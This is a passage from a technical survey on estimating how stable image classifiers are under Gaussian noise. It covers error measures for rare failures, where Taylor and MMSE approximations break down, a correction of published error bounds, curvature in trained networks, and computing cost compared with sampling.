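The first term is the estimator's true squared error, and the second is the square of the sampling standard error. The cross term is zero because s is right on average and its error is unrelated to e.

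At p = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.005. A Gaussian error averages about 0.8 standard deviations in absolute size, so a perfect estimator would still have a measured mean absolute error of about 0.004. At p = 0.999, this error would be 0.00025, which is too small to matter in the running example. With only 100 copies, the error at p = 0.5 would be 0.04.

To remove the floor from a squared error:

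1. For each image, calculate (e − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1). The subtracted term equals the sampling variance on average.
2. Average the results over all images, keeping any negative values. Setting them to zero would bring some of the bias back.
3. Take the square root to return to the scale of p.

For example, if the root mean square difference is 0.007 on images with p near 0.5, the corrected error is √(0.000049 − 0.000025), or about 0.005.

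The same subtraction does not work for the mean absolute error. At p = 0.5, noise in a 10,000-copy reference gives even a perfect estimate an expected absolute difference of about 0.004. If an estimate is 0.009 too low, however, the noise raises its expected absolute difference only to 0.0091, so subtracting 0.004 would remove almost half of a real error. It is better to report the floor, which is the score a perfect estimator would get, next to the actual score. The mean absolute difference between two independent sampling runs, divided by √2, approximates this floor.

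One can also vary the number of copies, n, and plot the mean squared difference against 1/n. The points form a straight line, and extending it to 1/n = 0 gives the true squared error. For the exact formulas that Thompson and McCrory tested, that value would be close to zero.

An estimator that uses random copies, such as the MMSE estimator, has random error of its own. This error should stay in the score because anyone who uses the estimator will encounter it.

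### Rare failures and the Itakura–Saito loss

Squared error can be misleading when the probabilities being estimated are very small. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a language model gives a particular token the highest logit on random text. A logit is the score the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of at most 10⁻¹⁰ on these tokens, so it would look excellent by that measure.

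They used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true failure probability q and an estimate q̂, it is

L = q/q̂ − ln(q/q̂) − 1

The loss is zero when the estimate q̂ equals the true failure probability q. If q is 0.001, an estimate of 0.01 has a loss of 1.40 and an estimate of 0.0001 has a loss of 6.70, so underestimates count for much more than overestimates by the same factor. The formula has to use the failure probability, because with the probabilities of not failing, 0.999 and 0.99, in place of 0.001 and 0.01, the loss would be only 0.00004.

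Wu and Hilton give two reasons for choosing the Itakura–Saito loss. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. It is also a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true probability minimizes their expected loss by reporting the average of their beliefs about it. If q is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.01, for example, the best report is the average, 0.0055. Expected squared error on a logarithmic scale, which Wu and Hilton report as a check, is minimized by reporting 0.0032, which would understate the expected number of failures by more than 40%.

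The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several of their methods often gave. They therefore transformed each method's estimates x into axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. To limit overfitting, they scored each token using values of a, b and c fitted to the other tokens. But the transformation can also correct systematic errors. A method that always overestimated tenfold would score perfectly with a = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 1, so the results partly measure ranking.

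The baseline was the best constant answer, which is harder to beat than a fixed answer of zero or one. One method modeled the difference between the target token's logit and the highest logit as Gaussian, much like the estimators that use logit moments. Even after fitting, this method was barely better than the constant.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the transformation requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Their alternative loss is finite at zero. It adds up the distance from q along the way to q̂, giving each point t a weight of (t + ε)^(−α). With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Setting α = 1.5 and rescaling the result gives

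L = 2√m + 2/√m − 4

where m = q̂/q. This loss is the same for m and 1/m, so a tenfold error costs 2.96 in either direction. The rescaling divides the loss by √q, and only the loss before this step is a proper scoring rule. If q is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.01, the rescaled loss rewards an answer of 0.0032, as squared logarithmic error does. A positive ε keeps the loss finite at zero, but it has to come from the user. With α = 2, the penalty for answering zero is close to q/ε, so a tenfold smaller ε makes the penalty about ten times larger.

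Parulekar and Liu found that the choice of loss could reverse the ranking of two methods. A form of splitting that works on the model's internal values had the lower squared logarithmic error on all three models they tested, while an earlier method, which tends to overestimate, had the lower Itakura–Saito loss. In Wu and Hilton's earlier experiments, the two measures gave qualitatively the same results, perhaps because the fitted transformation removed much of the bias.

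Noise in the reference is a problem here too. Wu and Hilton's reference used 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear about four times, with a relative error of almost 50%. Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison without the noisiest reference values and found that the advantage of splitting was concentrated among rare events. The reference is least reliable for these events, so the advantage is less certain than it appears from the overall scores.

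### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Finding the least stable images requires only that the estimator rank images correctly, so a constant bias does no harm. Rank correlation measures agreement over the whole list, but a person debugging a classifier may look only at the least stable images. A more direct measure is the number of images that both sampling and the estimator place among the 100 least stable. If 100 images were picked at random from a test set of 10,000, on average one would be among the 100 least stable by sampling.

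Bias distorts a comparison between classes only if it differs between them. Suppose the average p is 0.92 for frogs and 0.90 for airplanes, and the estimator is 0.02 too low for frogs and 0.02 too high for airplanes. It then ranks airplanes above frogs, but if the classes have equally many images, its mean signed error over both is zero. Reporting the mean signed error for each class would reveal the opposite biases. An estimator that was 0.05 too low for both classes would have a larger absolute error but get the difference between them right.

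For rare failures, underestimates are usually the dangerous errors, so the Itakura–Saito loss is a reasonable choice. It also helps to report how many failure probabilities are too low by more than, say, a factor of two, and the largest such factor. An estimate of 0.99 for a true p of 0.999 errs in the safe direction because it overstates the failure probability. An upper limit on the failure probability for a new image still requires classifying noisy copies of that image and calculating an exact confidence limit from the number of failures, even if the average loss on tested images is good.

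## Where linear approximations break down

A linear estimate of the stability probability can fail because the margin curves slightly in many directions, curves strongly in a few, has kinks, or reaches zero at several boundaries with the same rival class. The table gives one example of each of the first three and two of the last, all with a single rival class. In the table, a and b are how far the noise moves the image along two perpendicular directions, in standard deviations, so they are independent standard Gaussian variables.

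| Cause | Margin | True p | Taylor | Nearest failure | MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight curvature in 3,072 directions | 1 + a + a small term for every pixel | 0.947 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.947 |
| Strong curvature in one direction | 1 + a − b² | 0.575 | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.500 |
| A kink | 2 − a, falling ten times as fast beyond a = 0.5 | 0.742 | 0.977 | 0.742 | 0.523 |
| Two boundaries at right angles | the smaller of 1 + a and 1 + b | 0.708 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
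| Two boundaries on opposite sides | the smaller of 1 + a and 1 − a | 0.683 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the clean image lies exactly on a crease between two linear pieces, so the Taylor estimate uses the slope just beside it.

### Many slight curves or a few strong ones

Near the clean image, a smooth margin is approximately

g(x + ε) ≈ g(x) + u·ε + ½ Σ_j λ_j ε_j²

where u is the gradient, λ_j is the curvature along direction j and ε_j is the noise along that direction. (The λ_j are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.) The curved term adds ½σ² Σλ_j to the margin on average, with a standard deviation of σ²√(½ Σλ_j²).

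If k directions have equal curvature and the rest have none, the average shift in the margin is √(k/2) times its standard deviation. For 3,072 directions that factor is 39, so the noise shifts the margin by an almost constant amount, as in the worked example for the MMSE estimator. For a single direction the factor is 0.7, and the shift varies too much to be treated as a constant.

In the second row of the table, b² averages 1, so the MMSE estimator lowers the margin from 1 to 0 and gives p = 0.5. But b² is below 0.46 on half the copies and above 3.8 on one copy in twenty.

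Those occasional large values matter most for stable images. If the margin is 4 + a − b², the Taylor estimator gives a failure probability of 0.003% and the MMSE estimator gives 0.135%. The true value is about 5.5%, because a large b² can make the margin negative. The MMSE estimate is about one-fortieth of the true value, even though its average margin is exactly right.

The error in a linear estimate of a margin's variance has no upper limit. Kuang and Lin give the example of a network that outputs the sine of its input. If the input has mean zero and variance 100, linearization at zero gives an output variance of 100, but the true variance is 0.5.

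### Kinks in a ReLU network

A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and its slope changes abruptly where two regions meet. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, point out that the Hessian of such a network's logits is exactly zero at a typical image. A correction based on second derivatives at that point would therefore be zero. They instead measure how much the gradient changes over a short step.

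In the table's third row, the slope at the clean image predicts that the margin will reach zero two standard deviations away. But the margin becomes ten times as steep after half a standard deviation, so it reaches zero at 0.65 standard deviations. The MMSE line averages the two slopes and underestimates p. The nearest-failure method is exact here because the margin changes along only one direction, which makes the boundary flat.

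Alfadly and colleagues linearized most of LeNet, keeping one ReLU layer intact, and measured the resulting error in the logits. On a randomly chosen MNIST image, making the noise four times as strong raised the error from 0.024 to 0.098 when they kept the first ReLU layer, and from 0.033 to 0.133 when they kept the third.

For a smooth function under weak noise, quadrupling the noise should increase the error about 16-fold. Here the error only quadrupled, as it would if the function had kinks very close to the image. This evidence is weak because it comes from one image, but it suggests that reducing the noise may lower the error less than a smooth formula predicts.

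### Several boundaries with one rival class

The multivariate normal CDF accounts for several rival classes, but it gives each only one flat boundary. A network that labels an image as a cat may switch to dog when the image changes in any of several directions. The estimator uses only one margin between cat and dog, so it represents all of those directions with a single slope.

When two boundaries are at right angles, averaging the gradient over noisy copies helps. Copies nearer to one boundary have one gradient, the rest have the other, and the average points between them. The estimate is 0.731, close to the true value of 0.708.

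Boundaries on opposite sides of the image have opposite gradients, which cancel in the average. Suppose the prediction holds only while one coordinate of the noise, ε₁, stays between −σ and σ. The margin can be the distance to the nearer boundary:

g = σ − |ε₁|

The true p is 0.683, the probability that a Gaussian variable stays within one standard deviation of its mean. Just beside the centre, the margin is σ and its gradient has length 1, so the Taylor estimate is Φ(1) = 0.841, which is too high because it accounts for only one of the two boundaries.

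The exact MMSE fit does worse. The slope is 1 on half of the noisy copies and −1 on the other half, so it averages to zero and the fitted line is flat. Its height is the average margin, σ(1 − √(2/π)) = 0.202σ. This is positive, so the fit gives every noisy copy a positive margin and the estimate is p = 1.

Using more copies does not help, because the estimate moves away from the truth and towards 1 as their number grows. With five copies, the slopes are each 1 or −1 and can't cancel completely, so their average has a length of at least 0.2. If the average margin is exact, the estimate will be 0.844, 0.632 or 0.580, depending on the slopes' signs.

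The estimate can be even more erratic when the margin is smooth. Suppose the margin is (1.1σ)² − ε₁², which puts the boundaries at ±1.1σ. Its average is positive and its average slope is zero, so the estimate is 1. If the boundaries move in to ±0.9σ, the average becomes negative and the estimate drops to 0, although the true p falls only from 0.729 to 0.632.

An image would rarely lie exactly midway between two parallel boundaries, but the problem persists off centre. If one boundary is at −σ and the other at 2σ, the true p is 0.819, but the Taylor estimator gives 0.841 and the MMSE estimator gives 0.943.

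Moment propagation does better because it uses the margin's whole variance. The margin σ − |ε₁| has a standard deviation of 0.603σ, so a Gaussian with the same mean and variance is positive with probability 0.631. A network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units can compute this margin, so the propagated mean and variance would be exact.

### The published error bounds

Han and colleagues published upper bounds on the error of the Taylor and MMSE estimators for quadratic margins. With the clean image at the origin, the margins are

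g_i(ε) = c_i + u_i·ε + εᵀA_iε

where the matrix A_i is half the Hessian and has no negative eigenvalues. The noise has variance σ²/d per pixel value, so in this section σ is the approximate length of the whole noise vector. Let λ_i be the largest eigenvalue of A_i. The bound for the Taylor estimator is

|p − p_Taylor| ≤ k σ^(C−1) Π_{i≠t} λ_i / ‖u_i‖

where Π multiplies one term per rival class, and k is the highest density of the Gaussian in the multivariate normal CDF.

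This bound cannot be right. If one rival class has a flat boundary, its λ_i is zero, which makes the whole product zero even if every other boundary curves. For example, if a third class with a flat boundary very far away is added to the table's first example, the bound implies that the Taylor estimate is exact, but its error is still 0.947 − 0.841 = 0.106.

The mistake is in how the proof compares two joint events. Let z_i be the linear part of margin i, measured in standard deviations. The curved term raises z_i by between 0 and δ_i. The Taylor estimator counts a copy as stable if every z_i is positive, while the network keeps its label if every z_i is positive after the curved term is added. The estimator and the network therefore disagree on a copy when the label holds but at least one z_i is zero or less.

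The proof instead calculates the probability that every z_i lies in its gap, between −δ_i and 0. This leaves out copies whose margin over dog is in the gap but whose margin over frog is well above zero. The union sign printed at this step would give a valid upper bound, since only one margin would have to lie in its gap, but the next line integrates over the region where all of them do.

Suppose two perpendicular boundaries both pass through the clean image, and curvature raises each margin by 0.1 standard deviations. The Taylor estimate is 0.5² = 0.25 and the true value is Φ(0.1)² = 0.291, so the error is 0.041. The printed bound on this error is 0.1 × 0.1/(2π) = 0.0016, about 26 times too small.

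A correct bound adds the classes instead of multiplying them. At least one z_i must lie in its gap for the two counts to disagree, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Each z_i has a standard deviation of 1, so its density never exceeds 1/√(2π), and

|p − p_Taylor| ≤ Σ_{i≠t} P(−δ_i < z_i ≤ 0) ≤ Σ_{i≠t} δ_i / √(2π)

For the two perpendicular boundaries, this gives 0.080, about twice the true difference. The result does not depend on the correlations between the margins, but the printed bound depends on them through k, which grows without limit as two boundaries become parallel.

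The proof also loses a factor of √d. With a variance of σ²/d per pixel value, u_i·ε has a standard deviation of σ‖u_i‖/√d, but the proof divides by σ‖u_i‖. The curved term adds at most about λ_iσ², so the gap in standard deviations is

δ_i = √d σ λ_i / ‖u_i‖

The printed bound omits a factor of √d, which is 55 for a CIFAR image. The first example in the table isolates this mistake because it has only one rival class, so nothing is multiplied across classes. With noise of length 5.54, λ = 0.02 and ‖u‖ = 10, the printed bound is 0.0044, but the actual error is 0.106. Restoring the missing factor raises the bound to 0.245.

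The two mistakes make Han and colleagues' bounds too small overall. Han and colleagues call the bounds rather pessimistic because noise seldom lies along the direction of greatest curvature. Using the largest eigenvalue for every direction does inflate the bounds, but by less than the two mistakes shrink them.

The main conclusion still holds. The noise scale and the curvature relative to slope limit the error, which is zero if all the margins are linear. The corrected bound also applies to margins that curve downwards, if λ_i is the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value.

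For the MMSE estimator, the published bound replaces λ_i with the difference between the largest and the average eigenvalue. It has the same two mistakes and covers only copies on which the curved term is larger than average. A correct version must also use the greater of two differences, the one between the largest and the average eigenvalue and the one between the average and the smallest.

Han and colleagues conclude from their bounds that the MMSE estimator has a smaller error than the Taylor estimator. This does not follow, because the bounds are upper limits, and the estimator with the smaller limit can still have the larger error. For the margin 2 + a + b², which curves upwards as the propositions require, the true failure probability is 0.0092. The Taylor estimator gives 0.0228 and the MMSE estimator gives 0.00135. The MMSE estimate has the smaller absolute error, but it is only about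 a seventh of the true value, while the Taylor estimate is about two and a half times the true value.

If the function curves downwards, even the absolute error can be larger for the MMSE estimate than for the Taylor estimate. For 4 + a − 5b², the true p is 0.622, the Taylor estimate is almost exactly 1 and the MMSE estimate is 0.159.

### Curvature in trained networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of a ResNet-18's loss at 100 random test images, using CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house-number photographs. The loss, which training reduces, was the negative logarithm of the softmax for the true class. Only a few of the curvature's 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and fine-tuning the network on adversarial examples for 10 or 20 passes through the data made those much smaller.

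This suggests that strong curvature in a few directions is common in ordinary networks, but it does not rule out an effect from the many small eigenvalues. At σ = 0.1, 3,000 eigenvalues of 0.04 shift the average as much as one eigenvalue of 120, but they would look like zero on a plot scaled to show the large one.

Adversarial attacks also test how linear a network is. A one-step attack uses only the slope at the clean image, so if the network is locally linear, further steps should reduce accuracy only slightly more. With pixel changes of up to 4 on a scale of 255, the ordinary network still classified 38.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after a one-step attack, but only 0.2% after a 20-step attack. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The slope at the clean image was evidently a poor predictor of the ordinary network's behavior, at least in the directions an attacker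 chooses.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained networks to have low curvature directly. Their method, CURE, takes a short step from the image in the direction given by the signs of the gradient's entries, and penalizes the squared change in the gradient. A ResNet-18 trained this way was 36.3% accurate under a stronger 20-step attack, compared with 0.0% for normal training and 43.7% for adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%.

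The step in CURE is 1.5 long on a scale from 0 to 255. Noise with σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves a CIFAR image more than 900 times as far. Low curvature over the step therefore does not guarantee that the margin changes linearly over the distance the noise moves the image.

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) defines normalized curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. This measure suits linear estimates of p better than the Hessian alone, because multiplying all the logits by ten makes a margin's Hessian ten times as large but leaves p unchanged.

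Low-curvature networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function whose sharpness the network learns. They also limit how much each layer can stretch its input, and training penalizes both sharpness and stretching. The table gives averages over the CIFAR-100 test set for ResNet-18 networks. The gradient penalty discourages steep slopes in the loss.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalized curvature | Clean accuracy |
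|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% |
| Low-curvature with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% |
| Smooth activation with weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% |

The differences are large, although the standard network's value has an uncertainty of 75 over two runs. Accuracy falls only slightly, partly because the adversarial training here used weak attacks. The low-curvature method took about 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 100 for standard training and 500 for CURE or adversarial training.

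Even the low curvature values are too high for the corrected bound to be useful. If a margin had a normalized curvature of 271 everywhere, limiting the Taylor error to 0.1 with one rival class would require σ to be below about 0.0000006 per pixel value. With a curvature of 25, the limit would be about 0.000006. The bound is correct, but it assumes the greatest curvature in all 3,072 directions, so it gives almost no information about actual errors at σ = 0.1.

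The measurements also concern the loss rather than the margins, and the softmax adds curvature to the loss. With two classes and a perfectly linear margin that has a value of 2 and a slope of length 10, every linear estimator would be exact, but the loss would have a normalized curvature of 8.8. Halving the slope would reduce the normalized curvature to 4.4, although the margin would be just as linear. Srinivas and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the gradient penalty's effect on curvature.

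The softmax may also explain another measurement. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and the direction of greatest curvature. Its absolute value averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, while two random directions would give about 0.02. For a linear margin with two classes, the softmax alone would give exactly 1. The rise to 0.90 would therefore be expected if the margins had become nearly linear and most of the remaining curvature came from the softmax.

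Han and colleagues also tried the MMSE estimator on networks trained with a gradient penalty. It stayed accurate up to larger noise scales there than on ordinary networks, which they attribute to greater local linearity. But a gradient penalty also makes slopes less steep, which brings p closer to one and makes it easier to estimate. A low-curvature network without the gradient penalty would help separate the two explanations, because its slopes are about as steep as a standard network's.

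Srinivas and colleagues tested how much gradients change under random noise. Low-curvature networks with a gradient penalty had gradients about ten times as stable as a standard network's, and the trend closely matched their theory. However, they used noise with a total length between 0.001 and 0.1. On a CIFAR image, a length of 0.1 corresponds to σ = 0.0018 per pixel value, which is far below σ = 0.1.

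The loss gradient was more than ten times as long on test images as on training images, while normalized curvature differed by only 2.5% in the standard network. An estimator's accuracy on training images may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

### Warning signs

A large gap between the Taylor and MMSE estimates shows that the slope or the average margin changes under noise. Every row of the table at the start of this section has such a gap, but the gap doesn't show which estimate is better. The MMSE estimate is exact in the first row, while in the last row its error is twice that of the Taylor estimate.

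Agreement between the two estimators is weaker evidence, because both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the margin is 2 + a + b² − c², where c is the movement along a third direction. The b² and c² terms cancel on average, so both estimators give a failure probability of 0.023. The true value is 0.136, about six times as high.

Gradients that vary between noisy copies would reveal this problem. Let s² be the mean squared length of the difference between a copy's gradient and the average gradient. The variance of the margin around its best straight line is then at most

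σ²s²/2

One can prove this by expanding the margin in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian noise. The limit is exact for quadratic margins. In the example with two cancelling curves, the limit is 4, while the variance of the straight line is 1. If s² is close to zero, the margin must be nearly linear over the noise. A large s² is less conclusive, because rapid small wiggles can change the gradient a lot and the margin very little.

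A more direct check is the share of the margin's variance that the linear approximation explains, σ²‖v‖²/Var(g), where v is the average gradient. The MMSE estimator already computes the margins and gradients this requires. The share is 1 for a linear margin, 0.2 for the two cancelling curves and 0 for boundaries on opposite sides. It does not determine the size of the error in p, since it is about 0.7 for both the kink and the boundaries at right angles, where the MMSE errors are 0.22 and 0.02 respectively.

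Checking a few fixed points can miss all the variation in a network's output. Kuang and Lin describe a sine-wave network that outputs zero at all three points used by a standard approximation, so the estimated variation is zero.

The variation in gradients is the only one of these signs that has been measured systematically in the work above, and Srinivas and colleagues compared it with curvature, not with errors in p. Han and colleagues plotted the errors of both estimators but did not test whether the gap between them predicts the error on a given image. The MMSE estimates did lose accuracy as the noise scale grew, and did so sooner on networks trained without a gradient penalty, so a large σ on such a network is the best-supported reason for caution.

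Counting labels on a random subset of images tests the estimates directly. With 400 copies per image, the standard error is at most 0.025, which is small enough to detect the larger errors in the table. Counting would also detect the error for the stable image with the margin 4 + a − b², where about 22 of the 400 copies would fail but the MMSE estimator predicts fewer than one failure.

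## Cost compared with sampling

The time sampling takes depends on how many noisy copies of an image are classified. Classifying 100 copies takes about a hundredth of the work of classifying 10,000, while the standard error is only ten times larger. An estimator can be far faster than one sampling run and slower than another, so calling it "faster than sampling" means little unless both methods have the same error.

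### The published runtimes

Han and colleagues timed their estimators on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18 and noise with σ = 0.1. They ran the calculations both one at a time and in batches that let the processor handle many copies in parallel. The table gives the total times for all 50 images on a graphics processor (GPU), in minutes and seconds.

| Method | Copies per image | One at a time | Batched |
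|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 100 | 0:12 | 0:01 |
| Sampling | 1,000 | 2:00 | 0:04 |
| Sampling | 10,000 | 19:56 | 0:35 |
| Taylor | none | 0:02 | under 0:01 |
| MMSE | 5 | 0:06 | 0:02 |
| MMSE | 100 | 1:42 | 0:06 |

The paper reports that the Taylor estimator is 35 times as fast as sampling and the MMSE estimator 17 times as fast. These figures appear next to the one-at-a-time runtimes, which would give factors of about 600 and 200. They match the batched runtimes, where sampling took 35 seconds, the MMSE estimator two and the Taylor estimator less than one. Batched runtimes are also the fairer basis, because hardly anyone would classify 10,000 copies one by one on a GPU. Since the times are rounded to whole seconds, the factor of 17 could be from about 14 to 24.

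A bigger problem is that the MMSE runtime is for five copies per image, while Han and colleagues tested the estimator's accuracy with 500. If the batched time grows in proportion to the number of copies, 500 would take about 30 seconds. Extending a straight line through the times for 50 and 100 copies (four and six seconds) gives 22 seconds. With 500 copies, the MMSE estimator would therefore be only about 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as sampling with 10,000.

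Han and colleagues justify the five copies with a convergence plot, in which the MMSE estimate settles after 5 to 10 copies. However, so few copies leave a large random error for a single image near a boundary. Measuring accuracy at five copies would show how much this error matters, and at the batched speed the MMSE estimator would process the whole CIFAR-10 test set in less than seven minutes.

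The sampling runs could also have been much shorter. Sampling 100 copies in batches took one second, half as long as the MMSE estimator took with five copies. The standard error with 100 copies is at most 0.05 for each image. With 1,000 copies, sampling took four seconds and the standard error is at most 0.016. The 10,000 copies in the headline comparison give more precision than many applications need.

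### What each copy costs

The MMSE estimator needs fewer copies than sampling but more computation per copy. Sampling needs only a forward pass, which runs a copy through the network once to get the logits. The MMSE estimator also needs a backward pass to get gradients. Han and colleagues estimate that the two passes together take three times as many arithmetic operations as a forward pass alone. The difference in their runtimes was larger. When they ran 100 copies per image one at a time, an MMSE copy took 8.5 times as long as a plain copy on a GPU and 14 times as long on a CPU.

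The number of classes probably explains this. The formula needs the gradient of every margin, so a network with ten classes requires nine or ten backward passes per copy. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the pixels takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so each copy takes the equivalent of roughly 11 forward passes. With 100 classes, five MMSE copies would take about as much computation as 500 plain ones, unless the program skipped rival classes that the network is very unlikely to predict under noise. The published runtimes are all for the ten-class network.

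The multivariate normal CDF also gets slower to compute with more classes, because programs evaluate it by random sampling when the margins are correlated. Han and colleagues therefore also tested replacing it with a simple formula, 1/(1 + Σ exp(−z_i)), where z_i is the margin over class i in standard deviations. With ten classes, this saved almost no time. Both versions took 6 minutes 47 seconds for 50 copies per image on the ordinary processor.

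Whether the extra work per copy is worthwhile depends on the image. Suppose the network is linear, so that the MMSE estimator has no bias and its only error comes from the average margin. With N independent copies and two classes, that error changes the estimate of p by about φ(z)/√N, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Setting this equal to the standard error of sampling gives the number of plain copies that match one MMSE copy:

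n/N = p(1 − p) / φ(z)²

| True p | Plain copies that match one MMSE copy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 88 |

One MMSE copy takes as much computation as 8.5 to 14 plain ones, so the two methods are about equally efficient at p = 0.99. Sampling is more efficient for less stable images, by a factor of five to nine at p = 0.5, and the MMSE estimator is more efficient for more stable ones. Using each noise vector with both signs would make the MMSE estimator much more efficient here.

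Han and colleagues also found that a forward and backward pass together need about twice as much peak memory as a forward pass alone. They conclude that the MMSE estimator still uses less memory overall because it needs five iterations instead of 10,000. This doesn't follow, because a program can classify one batch of copies, add the result to a running count and reuse the same memory for the next batch. At equal batch size, sampling needs less memory, however many copies it classifies in total.

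### Error against computing time

A fair comparison plots the error of each method against its computing time. On logarithmic axes, sampling is a straight line, because its error halves whenever the time quadruples. The Taylor estimator is a single point, with one runtime and one error. The MMSE estimator starts as a falling curve and levels off at the error that remains however many copies it averages. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* applies the same standard to estimates of the accuracy of very small trained models, asking how close an estimate comes to the true value for a given amount of computing. (The Alignment Research Center develops methods for predicting a network's behavior from its weights.)

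An estimator with a fixed bias b is better than sampling only until the sampling error drops below b. The two are equal at

n = p(1 − p) / b²

copies. Take images with a true p of 0.9 for which the Taylor estimator gives 0.93, so b = 0.03. On the ordinary processor, running one calculation at a time, the Taylor estimator took eight seconds for 50 images. Sampling can classify about 13 copies per image in that time, with a standard error of 0.083, so the Taylor estimate is clearly better.

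Sampling reaches an error of 0.03 with 100 copies, which took 59 seconds, so the Taylor estimator is about seven times as fast at equal error. Sampling can reduce the error to 0.01 with 900 copies, in about nine minutes. The Taylor estimate stays 0.03 too high regardless of computing time. Compared with the full run of 10,000 copies, the Taylor estimator would be about 760 times as fast, but the sampled values would be ten times as accurate.

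The bias can also be so large that sampling is more accurate even with very few samples. In the earlier example of slight curvature in 3,072 directions, the Taylor estimate is 0.106 too low. Counting labels on five copies has a smaller typical error and takes less computation than the Taylor estimate.

Sampling also has an advantage for averages, because averaging over images reduces its random errors but doesn't remove a bias the images share. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images. Thirteen copies of each would take about as much compute as the Taylor estimates and give 13,000 draws. The average p of the class would then have a standard error of at most 0.0044, and the Taylor estimator would need an average bias below that to do better. For comparing frogs with airplanes, one of the uses that Han and colleagues propose, a short sampling run may well be the best choice.

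### Wide random networks

Tests of moment propagation often check accuracy without comparing the computation needed to reach equal error. Thompson and McCrory, for example, do not compare its computation with sampling's, leaving that to future work. Such a comparison is central to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which every value in a layer depends on all the values in the previous one, and its width is the number of values per layer. Wu and colleagues gave MLPs random weights and estimated their average output over Gaussian inputs.

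Wu and colleagues' method extends moment propagation to higher cumulants. Cumulants are a sequence of numbers that describe a distribution. The first are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and all later ones are zero for a Gaussian, so they describe how far a distribution departs from one. As with means and covariances, the method computes higher cumulants exactly through linear steps but uses a truncated series for activation functions. The user chooses the highest order, K, and they tested values from one to four.

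In a naive version of this method, the mean squared error stopped falling as the networks got wider. The covariance between two different values in a wide random network is small, so the later terms of its series hardly matter. But the variance of a single value does not shrink with width, and neither does the error from cutting off its series. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances, and the corresponding higher-order terms, separately. They also add one summary number when K is odd. With these changes, the mean squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^K at large widths n.

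They prove that for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the best version reaches a given mean squared error n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor, when the target error is small enough relative to the width. Most of their experiments used the ReLU, which the proof does not cover because it is not a polynomial.

Wu and colleagues calculated reference values from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs and measured computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs (single additions, multiplications and the like). They divided each squared error by the variance of a single output, so sampling with N inputs scores 1/N. An estimator that scores 0.0001 is therefore as accurate as sampling with 10,000 inputs, and the more efficient of the two is the one that uses fewer FLOPs.

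In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when K reached four. Sampling's error does not increase with depth, but Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method grows in proportion to L^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimate worse.

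The method loses part of its advantage when compared with sampling by running time. On GPUs, it still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that it was often slower. Wu and colleagues explain that their code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it handles inefficiently. Better code may fix this, but someone choosing a method today would have to rely on current running times.

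The results for rare events are the most relevant to very stable images. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation with K = 3 to estimate the probability that an output exceeds 3, using about as many FLOPs as 5,695 samples would take. The relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities around two in a million, a hundred times lower than one in 5,695. At such probabilities, sampling was less accurate than always answering zero. Fitting a Gaussian to the sampled outputs and taking the probability from its tail was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than cumulant propagation, mostly because it ignored the third and higher cumulants, which estimates of p that assume Gaussian margins also ignore.

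The Alignment Research Center is running a contest to improve on these methods, with a score that accounts for compute. According to the rules on AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, the score is the squared error multiplied by the share of a fixed FLOP budget that the method uses, with any share below one half counted as one half. Plain sampling gains nothing from using more than half the budget, because doubling the number of samples halves the squared error but doubles the share. Sampling methods may also compete.

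One team reported on the contest forum, in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, that it had spent most of its effort on formulas because it misread a column in a comparison table and believed they beat sampling with the same amount of computing. It then switched to a refined form of sampling, which it says scored 2.2 times better than plain sampling with equal computing.

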